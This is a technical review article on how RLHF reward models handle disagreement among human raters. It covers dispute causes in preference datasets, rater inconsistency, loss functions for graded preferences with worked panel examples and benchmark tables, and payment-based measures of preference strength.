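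| Refusals | Both responses refuse | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Hallucinations, degenerate outputs and other errors | 14% | 24% |

The shares add up to about 160% because the causes overlap. One underspecified task was to pretend to be a PostgreSQL server, a kind of database program. The model could reasonably introduce itself as a server and describe its qualities, as it did in one response, or display a command prompt and wait for input, as it did in the other.

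In one example of disagreement over style, a user asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift. One response was 356 words long and discussed factors to consider, while the other was 53 words long and said that it depends on personal preference. In an example involving refusal, a user asked for acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet. One response said that there are none, and the other began to list some.

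The example of an error involves a question about how to find a generator of the multiplicative group of integers modulo n. One response recommended Pollard's rho algorithm, which factors integers, and the other recommended the Sieve of Eratosthenes, which lists prime numbers. Neither method finds a generator, but a rater unfamiliar with the mathematics could easily mistake either response for a good one.

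Zhang and colleagues find that factors such as verbosity, complexity and vague prompts influenced more than 75% of the disputes, and conclude that most disagreement comes from individual taste. These disputes are more like disagreements over which goldfish poem is better than disagreements over whether a drug dose is correct. A dissenter is most likely to have noticed something the others missed in the 24% of HelpSteer2 disputes that involve errors.

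This conclusion depends on the coders' judgement of what divided the raters. Raters may have disagreed about two responses of different lengths for some other reason, and a rater may prefer the longer one because it looks thorough, without checking it. Leaving out pairs where everyone's preference was slight probably also removed many of the noisier disputes. The individual shares are also rough, since even with 100 pairs, a figure of 14% has a margin of error of about seven percentage points.

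The mix of causes also depends on the prompts. MultiPref includes prompts from an Anthropic dataset about harmlessness, which helps explain why its raters often disagreed about safety refusals. The HelpSteer2 sample contained no such disagreements.

### Can a reward model recognise a dispute?

Zhang and colleagues trained reward models from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta. They trained one version on the majority's choice for each pair and another on every rater's label separately. On pairs not used in training, they then measured the average probability each model gave to the response it scored higher. A value of 0.5 would mean that the model scored both responses equally.

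| Test pairs | MultiPref, majority labels | MultiPref, all labels | HelpSteer2, majority labels | HelpSteer2, all labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody opposed the majority's choice | 0.786 | 0.669 | 0.751 | 0.718 |
| Most raters called it a tie | 0.663 | 0.580 | 0.673 | 0.631 |
| Diverging | 0.798 | 0.663 | 0.722 | 0.678 |
| Diverging, significant preferences on both sides | 0.820 | 0.690 | 0.731 | 0.694 |

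On MultiPref, the model trained on majority labels gave the preferred response a slightly higher probability in diverging pairs than in pairs where no rater opposed the majority. The probability was highest where raters on both sides had strong preferences. Training on every label lowered the probabilities for all groups, but they still differed little between groups. On HelpSteer2, the probabilities were lower for diverging pairs, as they should be, but only slightly.

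When raters split two to two on a pair of responses, training with log loss gives the pair a margin of zero only if the model can set that margin independently of other pairs. These models had to score new responses using what they had learned from other pairs. If most raters prefer longer answers, the model learns to reward length and gives a large margin to two responses of very different lengths, even though large differences in length often cause raters to disagree.

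To represent disputes, Zhang and colleagues give each response two numbers, a mean reward μ and a standard deviation σ. The difference in reward between A and B then follows a normal distribution with mean μ_A − μ_B and variance

σ_A² + σ_B² − 2ρσ_Aσ_B

The correlation ρ, used only in training, rises with the share of raters who called the pair a tie, because people tend to give similar responses similar scores. If A's score minus B's is between −0.5 and 0.5, the pair is a tie. A difference from 0.5 to 1.5 means that A is slightly better, and a larger one means that A is significantly better. Negative differences favor B by the same thresholds. Training adjusts the means and standard deviations so that the area under the curve for each label matches the share of raters who gave that label as closely as possible.

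In the panel's graded version, four raters tick "A slightly better" and one ticks "B much better". If the curve can move freely, it fits these labels best with a mean of about 0.4 and a standard deviation of about 1.25. If all five had ticked "A slightly better", the mean would lie between 0.5 and 1.5 and the standard deviation would be close to zero. A wins in both cases, but the wide curve preserves one rater's strong objection.

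Zhang and colleagues flag a pair as disputed when the standard deviations are large compared with the gap between the means. They measure success by AUROC, here the chance that the model ranks a random diverging pair as more disputed than a random agreed one. Guessing gives 0.5. On MultiPref, the ordinary reward models scored slightly worse than guessing, at 0.458 with majority labels and 0.438 with all labels. The new model reached 0.615, which means it still ranked the wrong pair first nearly four times in ten. It predicted raters' choices about as accurately as the model trained on majority labels (66.4% against 66.3%). On HelpSteer2, the new model reached 0.582, while a model that predicted the whole distribution of 1-to-5 scores reached 0.648.

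Language models used as judges have the same weakness. On MultiPref, the judge that Zhang and colleagues tested picked a winner in 73.8% of diverging pairs and 73.1% of those where raters agreed. They also used their HelpSteer2 model to find the 50 most divisive prompts in WildBench, a public benchmark that uses a language model as judge. In 21 of these, the dispute was over whether to comply or refuse, and the judge always preferred the response that complied. In six others, a model had asked the user to clarify a vague request, and that response lost five times. A model designed to refuse or ask questions in contested cases will therefore lose points for doing so.

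### Raters who contradict themselves

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that raters often don't hold the preferences they report. Explaining a dispute by differences in taste assumes that they do. The argument draws on survey research going back to 1964, when the political scientist Philip Converse found that people asked the same political question months apart often gave nearly random answers. Ghafouri and colleagues call an answer with no opinion behind it a non-attitude. A constructed preference is one that the rater forms on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind.

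The two public datasets contain ratings rather than comparisons. In PRISM, people chat with language models and score the responses on a 100-point scale. In *PluriHarms* (2026), raters in the US score the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100.

PRISM yielded 44 cases in which the same person gave identical responses from the same model scores at least 15 points apart on separate occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of these as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as confusion about the task and one as a real but unsettled opinion. One rater gave the same polite reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100.

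These figures don't show how common non-attitudes are, because the researchers examined only inconsistent answers. In their broader count, 136 of 683 pairs of similar items got scores at least 15 points apart, but only 65 of the 136 involved identical responses. In the other 71, the rater may have liked one response better. The three-day retest in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, where participants repeated 68% of their choices, is closer to RLHF because it used comparisons.

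Ghafouri and colleagues used PluriHarms to test how wording affects raters' scores. They judged that the two prompts in each of three pairs made the same request, yet in 16.7% of cases a rater's scores for the two differed by more than 30 points. One rater gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request to manipulate boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown, a difference that is hard to explain as a considered view about harm. The exact rate means little, because the whole analysis had only seven pairs and one researcher decided which were equivalent.

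The best-known figure from one study of the PluriHarms prompts is that filtering out inconsistent raters changes the majority's harm label for 18.6% of prompts. To identify those raters, the study used three language models to sort the prompts into themes such as self-harm or privacy. It then calculated the variance of each rater's scores within a theme and divided it by the variance expected from the same number of that rater's scores picked at random. Raters with a high ratio counted as inconsistent. To determine the majority label, the study repeatedly drew five raters per prompt and called the prompt harmful if most of them scored it above 50.

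Sampling only from the more consistent half of the raters, instead of from all of them, changed the labels of 17 prompts. Sampling only from the less consistent half changed 11. The 18.6% appears to be the sum of these counts, 28, divided by about 150 prompts. If so, removing the less consistent raters changed only about 11% of the labels. Removing half the raters at random would also change some labels, but Ghafouri and colleagues report no such comparison.

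The ratio also penalizes raters who make fine distinctions. One prompt in PluriHarms asks how a school records and shares grades, and another asks what personal details it keeps about its pupils. The average scores were 28 and 51, and Ghafouri and colleagues expected the second to be higher. Yet a rater who gave both prompts a 50 would add less variance than one who scored them differently, and so would look more consistent.

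The more consistent half of raters rated prompts 13 points more harmful on average. Ghafouri and colleagues take this as evidence that inconsistent raters make systematic errors, which averaging cannot remove. This bias may matter less for a reward model trained on comparisons, because a rater who scores every answer 13 points lower still ranks any two in the same order. The researchers leave open whether filtering out inconsistent raters improves reward models. Screening raters in advance would be difficult, because demographics, politics and psychological traits barely predicted who was inconsistent.

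### What a split vote leaves open

A split vote among a few raters gives a rough idea of how widely other people would disagree, but it doesn't explain why. In *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026) looked for evidence of the reasons in HateXplain, a dataset of 20,148 posts. Three crowdworkers labelled each post as hate speech, offensive or normal, and highlighted the words that justified their choice. If careless reading explained why some chose "hate speech" and others "offensive", those raters should have highlighted different words.

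When one rater called a post offensive and another called it hateful, 58.2% of pairs shared at least half of all the words that either had highlighted, and some had highlighted exactly the same words. This suggests that raters draw the line between offensive and hateful in different places. Some of these disagreements could still be mistakes, because a rater who misses the irony in a post may highlight the same words as one who gets it. Muhumuza and colleagues accept that when three raters split two to one, the one in the minority may have misread the post.

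MultiPref records which rater gave each label, so a researcher can check whether someone who preferred the shorter response to one prompt also does so on others, which would suggest a stable taste. These records can also be used to estimate how reliable each rater is. *RE-PO* (2025) reports that most MultiPref raters are reliable and a minority are less so. Huang, Zong and colleagues find a similar minority but attribute the lowest reliability scores mainly to people who had labelled very few pairs.

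Their method assumes that each pair of responses has one true preference. They describe this as a statistical device, not a claim that a correct answer exists, but the method can still label a rater with unusual, stable tastes as unreliable. HelpSteer2 does not identify its raters, so they treat the first score listed for each pair as one rater's, the second as another's, and so on up to six. Each of these six "raters" probably mixes the scores of many people.

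The most direct check is to ask the same rater again, but developers of most preference datasets rarely do this. Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that repeating 5% of the items would add $250 to a labelling budget of $5,000. If the panel's fifth rater chose B again a week later, the first choice would be much less likely to have been a slip, but it could still reflect a misunderstanding. A rater who always takes "helpful" to mean informative will keep disagreeing with one who takes it to mean emotionally supportive, and both will look consistent. The developer has to ask them what they think "helpful" means to discover this difference.

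## Four ways to train on a graded preference scale

In the panel's graded form, four raters tick "A slightly better" and one ticks "B much better". To train on these grades, a developer has to turn the words into numbers. Published losses do this by adding an offset to the margin, multiplying the loss by a weight, converting each grade to a soft label, or learning where on the margin scale each grade begins. With the values that developers usually choose, A scores higher than B under all four. The number of "slightly better" raters needed to balance one "much better" rater ranges from about 1.3 to 3, depending on the loss.

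### An offset on the margin

Meta's researchers introduced the offset in *Llama 2*. For a rater who prefers A, the loss is

−log σ(m − t)

where t is 3 for "significantly better", 2 for "better", 1 for "slightly better" and 0 for "negligibly better/unsure". (Most papers call t a margin too, but "offset" avoids confusion with m.) The aim was to make the reward model give more widely separated scores to answers that raters found more different. Under plain log loss, a margin of 3 in favour of the rater's choice leaves a loss of only 0.049. With an offset of 3, the same margin leaves a loss of 0.693, so training keeps pushing.

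A rater's pull at zero is now σ(t), which is 0.953 for the top grade, then 0.881, 0.731 and 0.5 for the grades below it. Since σ(t) never reaches 1, even the strongest preference counts less than twice as much as a negligible one. Two raters who tick "negligibly better/unsure" for A have a combined pull of 1, which outweighs the 0.953 of one rater who finds B significantly better.

On the panel, the four raters pull with 0.731 each and the fifth with 0.953, so A wins. The best margin solves

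4σ(1 − m) = σ(m + 3)

which gives m = 2.11. Hard labels without an offset gave 1.39, so recording the grades makes the reward model more confident in A, even though the only strong opinion on the panel favours B. The four raters' offsets raise the margin, and the fifth rater's offset does almost nothing to hold it down. Had the fifth rater ticked "B slightly better", the margin would have been 2.15, and an infinitely large offset would have brought it only to 2.10. At margins around 2, the fifth rater's loss already rises at nearly its maximum slope of 1, and a larger offset can't make it much steeper.

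Meta compared these offsets with a smaller set (1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0) and with no offset. On test pairs that raters had graded "significantly better", the reward model picked the rater's choice 79.1% of the time without an offset, 80.4% with the small offsets and 80.7% with the large ones. Across all grades, the figures were 62.5%, 63.0% and 62.9%, in the same order. The offsets also pushed the scores towards two extremes, and larger offsets had a stronger effect. Meta's researchers warned that reinforcement learning can be sensitive to such shifts.

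Meta dropped the offset for Llama 3 because its benefit shrank with scale, according to Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). As Liu and colleagues describe it, Meta instead kept only the comparisons that raters had graded "significantly better" or "better" and treated the two grades alike. Applied to each of the panel's five labels, that filter would remove the four "slightly better" labels, and B would win on the one that remained. Under the Llama 2 loss, B could not win whatever grade the fifth rater gave.

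Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, object that offsets lack a model of how people choose grades. *GaugeVLM* (2026), a paper on spatial reasoning in models that handle images and text, offers one. It assumes that a rater perceives each answer's value as its score plus random noise from a Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer tail on one side. The chance that A seems better than B by more than t is then σ(m − t), which is the Bradley–Terry model when t = 0.

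On this reading, a tick for "slightly better" means A seemed better by at least 1, so if all five raters tick "A slightly better", the loss keeps falling as the margin grows, just as it would if all five had ticked "A much better". Most people who call an answer slightly better presumably also mean that it isn't much better, but the offset doesn't capture that.

### A weight in front of the loss

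Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, put the number outside the logarithm. For a rater who prefers A, the loss is

−s log σ(m)

with a weight s of 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better". The pull at zero is s/2, so one "much better" counts as much as three "slightly better". Wang and colleagues point out that this is like repeating the pairs with stronger preferences in the training data. Unlike an offset, a weight doesn't require the margin to reach any particular size.

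The panel's ratings become a four-to-three vote. A wins with probability 4/7 (57%) and a margin of 0.29. If only three raters had preferred A, the pair would be tied.

The words "much better" don't imply a weight of 3. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) uses weights of 10, 3 and 1 in a version of this loss. With those weights, the fifth rater outweighs the other four by 10 to 4, and B wins at a margin of −0.92. Khorasani and colleagues audited HelpSteer3 but couldn't determine whether a stronger grade reflects a larger difference in value or the same difference with less noise, so their audit can't settle which weights are right. Payment and response time are other ways to measure preference strength that don't depend on what raters mean by "much".

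To test the weights, Wang and colleagues used a second set of labels for the HelpSteer2 responses, which Nvidia had collected alongside the 1-to-5 scores but not yet released. Three to five raters compared each pair directly, with three grades in either direction and no option for a tie, though they could reject both responses as invalid. The researchers then trained reward models from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct on 6,766 pairs. The table shows their accuracy on RewardBench, which has 2,985 pairs with a designated better response. (The overall figure is the mean of four category scores.)

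| Starting point | Log loss | With offset | With weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 91.5% | 91.5% | 92.7% |
| The same model, first trained to predict helpfulness scores | 92.7% | 93.0% | 93.7% |

When training started from the plain Llama model, weighting raised accuracy from 80.3% to 83.5% on the hard chat questions and from 90.5% to 93.2% on safety, but lowered it from 97.9% to 96.0% on reasoning. The advantage almost disappeared when Wang and colleagues applied the three losses directly to a language model through DPO. On Arena Hard, a benchmark in which a language model judges the answers, the scores were 52.8 for plain log loss, 52.6 with the offset and 52.9 with the weight, each with a margin of error of about three points.

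The training data contained few serious disagreements. For each pair, Wang and colleagues kept the three most similar grades, averaged them and rounded the result to a whole number. They dropped the 10% of pairs where even those three grades were more than two points apart, and the 22% where the average rounded to zero. These steps raised the measured agreement among raters from a kappa of 0.489 to 0.878.

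If we number the grades from −3 for "B much better" to 3 for "A much better", the panel's grades are 1, 1, 1, 1 and −3. The three most similar grades are all 1, so the pair enters training as "A slightly better", and the fifth rater's grade is dropped before any loss is applied. Weighting then gives a pair whose remaining raters agreed on "much better" three times the influence of this one. The improvement on RewardBench is therefore evidence for weighting clear-cut pairs more heavily, but it provides little evidence about whether a rater who feels strongly should count for more than another rater of the same pair.

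### Grades as soft labels

Apple's researchers chose soft labels for the models behind Apple Intelligence. As their 2024 report, *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models*, describes, the loss encourages a high predicted probability when the grade is high and a lower one when it is low. Afsharrad and colleagues give 0.95, 0.85, 0.75 and 0.65 as an example of values for the four grades. The loss for a rater who prefers A is the familiar

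−p log σ(m) − (1 − p) log σ(−m)

and a rater who prefers B gets a label of 1 − p.

The pull at zero is p − 0.5, so the top grade pulls with 0.45 and "slightly better" with 0.25, a ratio of 1.8. The panel's average label is

(4 × 0.75 + 0.05) / 5 = 0.61

and A wins at a margin of 0.45. In the panel's probability form, the same loss made B win, because the four raters had reported 60% instead of ticking a box that the developer reads as 75%. With the top grade at 95%, B wins whenever "slightly better" is worth less than about 61%.

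Soft labels preserve the difference between "slightly better" and "much better". If all five raters tick "A slightly better", the best margin is 1.10, which corresponds to 75%. If all five tick "A much better", it is 2.94. Offsets and weights would let the margin grow without limit in both cases.

Liu and colleagues justify such numbers with an assumption they call the "wisdom of the crowd". The name comes from a weight-judging competition that the statistician Francis Galton wrote about in 1907. The average of 787 guesses at the weight of an ox was 1,197 pounds, one pound less than the true weight. For preference labels, they assume that the average label over all possible raters equals the share of the population that prefers A, whichever scale the raters use. If 80% of people prefer A and raters can choose only 0, 0.5 or 1, the assumption holds when, for example, 40% call the pair a tie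 and 60% choose A, since 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 = 0.8.

Under this assumption, all scales have the same expected loss, because log loss is linear in the label. A finer scale still helps when data is limited. Liu and colleagues prove that it lowers the Rademacher complexity, which measures how easily a class of models can fit random noise. Finer scales also did better in their experiments, although the labels came from a larger reward model rather than from people.

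The assumption is hard to believe for real raters. Suppose everyone ticks "A slightly better", and the developer codes this as 0.75. The assumption then implies that a quarter of them would choose B if given only two options. Some might, if raters often tick "slightly better" when they have almost no preference, but in the HelpSteer3 audit, when the other raters were unanimous but gave low grades, one more rater agreed with them 96% of the time. Selecting pairs on which the others were unanimous raises that figure, but 75% still looks low for such pairs.

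Liu and colleagues suggest telling raters what the grades mean, so that "slightly better" stands for 75% of the population preferring that response. This would make the numbers less arbitrary, but raters would be predicting other people's preferences instead of reporting their own. A rater who loves the goldfish poem with the joke, but expects most people to prefer the tidy rhymes, should vote for the rhymes. A corrected spelling mistake should get the top grade, because nearly everyone prefers it, however little they care. The panel's fifth rater could tick "B much better" only if they expected nearly everyone to agree. The other four expect most people to prefer A, so at least one of the five must be badly wrong about how popular A is. Averaging makes sense for such errors, but the developer would no longer learn whether anyone strongly objects to A.

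The evidence on accuracy is mixed. Apple's 2024 report states that soft labels worked better than the offset from Llama 2, and Apple trained its next reward model in a similar way, according to *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2025). But *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) reports that soft labels on ambiguous pairs did not help a reward model tell similar responses apart, while an offset helped slightly.

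### Learned thresholds

Afsharrad and colleagues want to avoid choosing offsets, weights or probabilities by hand. They use ordinal regression, a statistical method for ordered categories such as star ratings. With three grades in each direction and a tie, six thresholds divide the margin scale into seven intervals:

−ζ₃ < −ζ₂ < −ζ₁ < ζ₁ < ζ₂ < ζ₃

A margin between −ζ₁ and ζ₁ corresponds to a tie, one between ζ₁ and ζ₂ to "A slightly better", and one above ζ₃ to "A much better". Training adjusts the thresholds together with the reward model. It also needs a penalty on large thresholds, because once every pair falls in the right interval, scaling up all the scores and thresholds together always lowers the loss.

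One version uses the likelihood of the grade. If a grade lies between thresholds a and b, the model gives it a probability of

σ(b − m) − σ(a − m)

and the loss is minus the logarithm of this. Differentiating gives a simple formula for the pull at zero, σ(a) + σ(b) − 1. For the top grade, b is infinite and the pull is σ(ζ₃), which is always less than 1.

Suppose training puts the thresholds at 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5. For the panel, "slightly better" then has a pull of 0.44 and "much better" a pull of 0.92, and A wins at a margin of 0.48. But if "slightly better" covered only margins from 0.1 to 0.3, its pull would be just 0.10, and B would win. The thresholds depend on how raters use the grades across the whole dataset, so the winner on this pair can depend on how raters graded unrelated pairs.

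The all-threshold loss treats each threshold ζ as a separate yes-or-no question, whether the margin m should lie above it, and adds up the log losses. Each threshold contributes −log σ(m − ζ) if the rater's grade lies above it and −log σ(ζ − m) if the grade lies below.

At m = 0, a threshold below the grade contributes a pull of σ(ζ), and a threshold above the grade contributes σ(ζ) − 1. A rater's total pull is therefore the sum of σ(ζ) over all the thresholds, minus the number of thresholds above the grade. Because the thresholds are symmetric about zero, they form pairs with σ(ζ) + σ(−ζ) = 1. With K thresholds on each side, the sum is K. A grade k has K − k thresholds above it, so

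pull = K − (K − k) = k

With K = 3, "A slightly better" has two thresholds above it and pulls with 3 − 2 = 1. "B much better" has all six above it and pulls with 3 − 6 = −3. (This derivation uses the intervals above. The all-threshold formula that Afsharrad and colleagues print is off by one for positive grades and would treat "A slightly better" as a tie.)

The panel's pulls add up to 4 − 3 = 1, so A wins wherever training puts the thresholds, which affect only the size of the margin. One "much better" label balances three "slightly better" labels, exactly as with the weights that Wang and colleagues chose by hand. Training with learned thresholds therefore still assumes that the grades are equally spaced, because that assumption comes from the number of thresholds between them.

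The table compares the losses on the panel, using the same illustrative thresholds for both ordinal versions. The ratio is the number of "slightly better" raters needed to balance one "much better" rater, so B wins if the ratio is above 4.

| Loss | Pull of "slightly better" | Pull of "much better" | Ratio | Best margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard labels | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.39 |
| Offsets 1, 2, 3 | 0.73 | 0.95 | 1.3 | 2.11 |
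| Soft labels 0.75, 0.85, 0.95 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 1.8 | 0.45 |
| Ordinal, likelihood | 0.44 | 0.92 | 2.1 | 0.48 |
| Weights 1, 2, 3 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 3 | 0.29 |
| Ordinal, all-threshold | 1 | 3 | 3 | 0.22 |
| Weights 1, 3, 10 | 0.5 | 5 | 10 | −0.92 |

Afsharrad and colleagues also tried letting the thresholds be asymmetric, in case raters are more reluctant to give strong grades in one direction than in the other. Under the all-threshold loss, asymmetry adds the same constant to every rater's pull, which favours the same side on every pair. If the constant favoured B by more than 0.2 per rater, B would win on the panel.

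### How the losses compare on benchmarks

Afsharrad and colleagues trained reward models from three small language models (Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Zephyr-7B) on HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3. The table shows their average accuracy on RewardBench. The models in the likelihood column use symmetric thresholds, while those in the last column (all-threshold) use asymmetric ones, so the exact result that grade k has a pull of k does not apply to them.

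| Data | Model | Offset | Weight | Soft labels | Likelihood | All-threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | Llama | 80.2% | 75.7% | 72.2% | 84.3% | 82.0% |
| HelpSteer2 | Mistral | 74.9% | 80.0% | 69.4% | 77.9% | 78.3% |
| HelpSteer2 | Zephyr | 76.8% | 78.1% | 80.7% | 76.8% | 79.2% |
| HelpSteer3 | Llama | 77.1% | 78.1% | 80.5% | 80.7% | 76.4% |
| HelpSteer3 | Mistral | 72.7% | 75.6% | 69.9% | 74.9% | 68.7% |
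| HelpSteer3 | Zephyr | 70.7% | 73.0% | 70.0% | 76.4% | 67.4% |

The likelihood loss with symmetric thresholds was best in three of these six settings. It was also best in four of six settings on a second benchmark, RM-Bench, where its accuracy ranged from 60.1% to 67.6%. Soft labels beat the offset in only four of the twelve settings, despite Apple's experience. The main comparison leaves out plain log loss, so it doesn't measure how much any of these methods gains over ignoring the grades.

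Each figure also comes from a single training run, and another experiment by Afsharrad and colleagues suggests that results vary a lot between runs. They moved some of the HelpSteer2 labels up or down one grade at random, then retrained the Llama model with the likelihood loss. The model scored 80.8% on RewardBench with 75% of the labels moved and 84.6% with all of them moved, which was slightly higher than its score with the original labels. Corrupting more labels is unlikely to have improved the model, so differences of about four points can probably arise by chance. Many of the gaps between the losses are no larger than that.

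The same experiment moved labels by only one grade, which never turns a preference for A into a preference for B. "A slightly better" can only become a tie or "A better". Afsharrad and colleagues nonetheless interpret the result as evidence that the method tolerates noise. When they replaced labels with random grades, which often reverse the preference, accuracy fell to 80.4% with a quarter of the labels replaced and 75.7% with half.

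They compared the likelihood loss with plain log loss in one setting, Llama trained on HelpSteer2. Switching from log loss to the likelihood loss reduced the number of wrongly ranked pairs on RewardBench from 433 to 282. The average margin on those pairs fell from 3.83 to 0.50, which they take to mean that the remaining errors were much less severe. Part of the drop in margin may reflect a change of scale. The likelihood loss penalizes large thresholds, which keeps all the scores small, while plain log loss has no such penalty. Dividing every score by ten would also divide the margins by ten, without changing any rankings.

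The most direct test of whether a model has learned the grades is to have it predict them. The Llama model trained on HelpSteer3 predicted the exact grade for about 55% of validation pairs and came within one grade for about 85%. On the 448 test pairs of HelpSteer2, it was exactly right for 29.7% and within one grade for 72.5%. Afsharrad and colleagues also froze models trained with the other losses and then fitted thresholds to them. The best of these came within one grade for 48.7% of the test pairs.

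In Wang and colleagues' figures for HelpSteer2, about 22% of pairs have an average grade of zero and another 33% have a slight preference one way or the other. Calling every pair a tie would therefore come within one grade about 55% of the time. The 72.5% is a real improvement on that, but a smaller one than the comparison with the frozen models suggests.

### Testing on disputed pairs

All these tests have one answer per pair, either a designated winner or a single grade that stands for several raters. If the recorded grade for the panel is "A slightly better", a reward model is scored as fully correct for predicting it, even if some raters disagreed. The tests therefore can't show whether a loss gives a strong minority opinion too much or too little weight, or whether the margin shrinks when raters disagree.

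In *Beyond the Binary*, Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024) ran one of the few tests of whether a reward model's probabilities match people's estimates of how preferences would split. They collected 150 pairs of answers from six datasets and asked three people to estimate, for each pair, how many out of ten people would prefer each answer. They then compared the average estimate with the reward model's probability.

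Their method starts with one human vote per pair and adds an offset that depends on how contested the pair seems. To estimate how contested it is, they asked Llama 3 70B to choose between the two answers ten times. A unanimous result gives an offset of 1 and an even split gives 0. A four-to-one split like the panel's would give 0.6.

On the 106 pairs with more than one acceptable answer, the correlation between the reward model's probabilities and the human estimates rose from 0.572 to 0.626. On the 44 pairs with a single correct answer, it barely changed (0.802 to 0.799). The gain is encouraging, but 0.05 on 106 pairs could easily be chance. The human estimates are also three people's guesses about what others would prefer, rather than actual votes from ten people.

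The method can do little for disputed pairs. With an offset of 0, the loss is plain log loss, which still pulls towards the one human vote with a force of 0.5, compared with 0.73 for a unanimous pair. The formula also ignores which answer the language model chose. If a human picked A and the language model picked B all ten times, the pair would still get the full offset in favour of A.

A stricter test would compare the whole distribution of grades with the one a model predicts. *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* (2026) trains models to predict such distributions. One of its losses is the earth mover's distance, which measures how far, on average, a prediction would have to move along the scale to match the real ratings. Suppose a model predicts that everyone will tick "A slightly better". To match the panel's ratings, a fifth of that prediction would have to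 move four steps, to "B much better", so the distance is 0.8 grades.

Ordinal regression already predicts a probability for every grade, but it would fit the panel badly. At its best margin of 0.48, with the thresholds from the example, the likelihood version predicts that 23% of raters will tick "A slightly better" and 5% will tick "B much better", when the real shares are 80% and 20%. It fits each pair with a single margin, which can shift the predictions towards A or B but cannot put a large group on one side and a small, strongly opposed group on the other. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* avoids this restriction by predicting, for each answer, a separate distribution of ratings that can have more than one peak.

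## Measuring strength of preference by payment and by response time

Two recent methods measure strength of preference without the developer having to decide how much a "much better" rating should count. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, asked raters what they would pay to get the better answer instead of the worse one. *ResponseRank* infers strength from how quickly a rater chose, or from how closely raters agreed about a pair of answers. With either method, one strong preference can outweigh several weak ones, but the developer must first decide when two people's preferences count as equally strong.

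### Why votes alone cannot identify the best model

Suppose training can produce only two models, which differ on two prompts. The first gives the better answer about a drug dose, and the second writes the better poem. Two developers agree on both judgements, but one cares more about doses and prefers the first model overall, while the other cares more about poems and prefers the second. If each developer labels the answers, their datasets will be identical. A training method that uses only the labels will therefore produce the same model for both, and one developer will get the model they like less. More labels wouldn't help, because the developers would agree on those too.

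Whitfill and Slocum give this proof, which covers every method that uses only which answer won, including RLHF and DPO. It assumes that a developer always gives the same verdict on a pair. If people make more mistakes when two answers are close in value, as the Bradley–Terry model assumes, the share of votes gives some information about how strong the preference is. Whitfill and Slocum reply that most datasets have only one label per pair, so this share usually can't be observed.

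In *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025) add that a developer would also have to know how raters' mistakes depend on the strength of their preferences. They consider a version of the Bradley–Terry model in which the chance of choosing an answer is its value divided by the sum of both values. Multiplying both values by 100 leaves that chance unchanged, so the developer can't tell an important question from a trivial one, even with unlimited votes.

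Zhao and colleagues also show how much a developer can lose. They assume that labels are unlimited and error-free and that raters agree, but that the language model can't pick the ideal strategy for every question. The table gives an example with the same structure, in which the model must use one strategy for three questions.

| Strategy | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
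| Direct | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Careful | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 2.7 |
| Unusual | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The careful strategy has the highest total value, but the direct one wins four of its six comparisons and the careful one only three. If the careful strategy were worth 0.1 on each question instead of 0.9, every comparison would have the same result, but the direct strategy would have the highest total value. Zhao and colleagues prove that for any method trained on votes, there are cases where the best available model is better than the one the method produces by a factor that grows with the square root of the number of strategies. But the number of strength measurements needed to keep the loss within a constant factor grows only with the square of the logarithm of the number of strategies, so a developer may not need to measure strength on every pair.

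### Squared error on payments

Whitfill and Slocum asked raters for the most they would be happy to pay to move from the worse answer to the better one. If w is that amount and m is the margin in favour of the better answer, the loss is

(m − w)²

For several raters of one pair, the best margin is their mean payment, with payments for B counted as negative. Suppose the panel's four unsure raters would each pay $1 for A and the fifth would pay $10 for B. The best margin is then

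(4 × 1 − 10) / 5 = −1.20

and B wins. A rater's pull at zero is proportional to the payment, so any payment above $4 would have been enough.

Whitfill and Slocum focus more on trade-offs between prompts. In their main example, one model corrects a dangerous medical error, an improvement worth 100, while another improves the style of two other answers, worth 0.2 each. The second model wins by two votes to one, but measuring preferences by payment puts the first ahead by 100 to 0.4.

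If the reward model can score each prompt separately, squared error reproduces all three payments, and the language model later earns most by correcting the medical error. Often, though, the prompts share a score. Suppose the same cautious style wins on the medical prompt and loses on the other two, so that the margin in its favour has to be the same number m on all three. Log loss on the votes gives m = log(1/2), or −0.69, and the cautious style loses. Squared error gives

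(100 − 0.2 − 0.2) / 3 = 33.2

and it wins easily. Such conflicts do arise in training. When Whitfill and Slocum followed 100 validation prompts through a DPO run, the average loss fell, but 27% of the prompts ended with a higher loss than they started with.

Whitfill and Slocum also prove that with payments for every pair, training on squared error and then maximizing the average reward always finds the best available model. The proof requires exact payments and assumes that a dollar is worth the same to a rater however much they have already spent. In practice, raters only stated amounts and paid nothing. Whitfill and Slocum rely on earlier research that found no major difference between stated and real payments.

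### The CardinalPrefs dataset

The resulting dataset, CardinalPrefs, contains more than 25,000 judgements by five people, a mix of undergraduates and experienced freelance labellers. The answers they judged came from Anthropic's public preference data and from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare language models. The labellers reported that naming an amount made each judgement only 6–10% slower. Some amounts are not in dollars, because Whitfill and Slocum also tried asking raters to value each improvement relative to a reference improvement worth 1.

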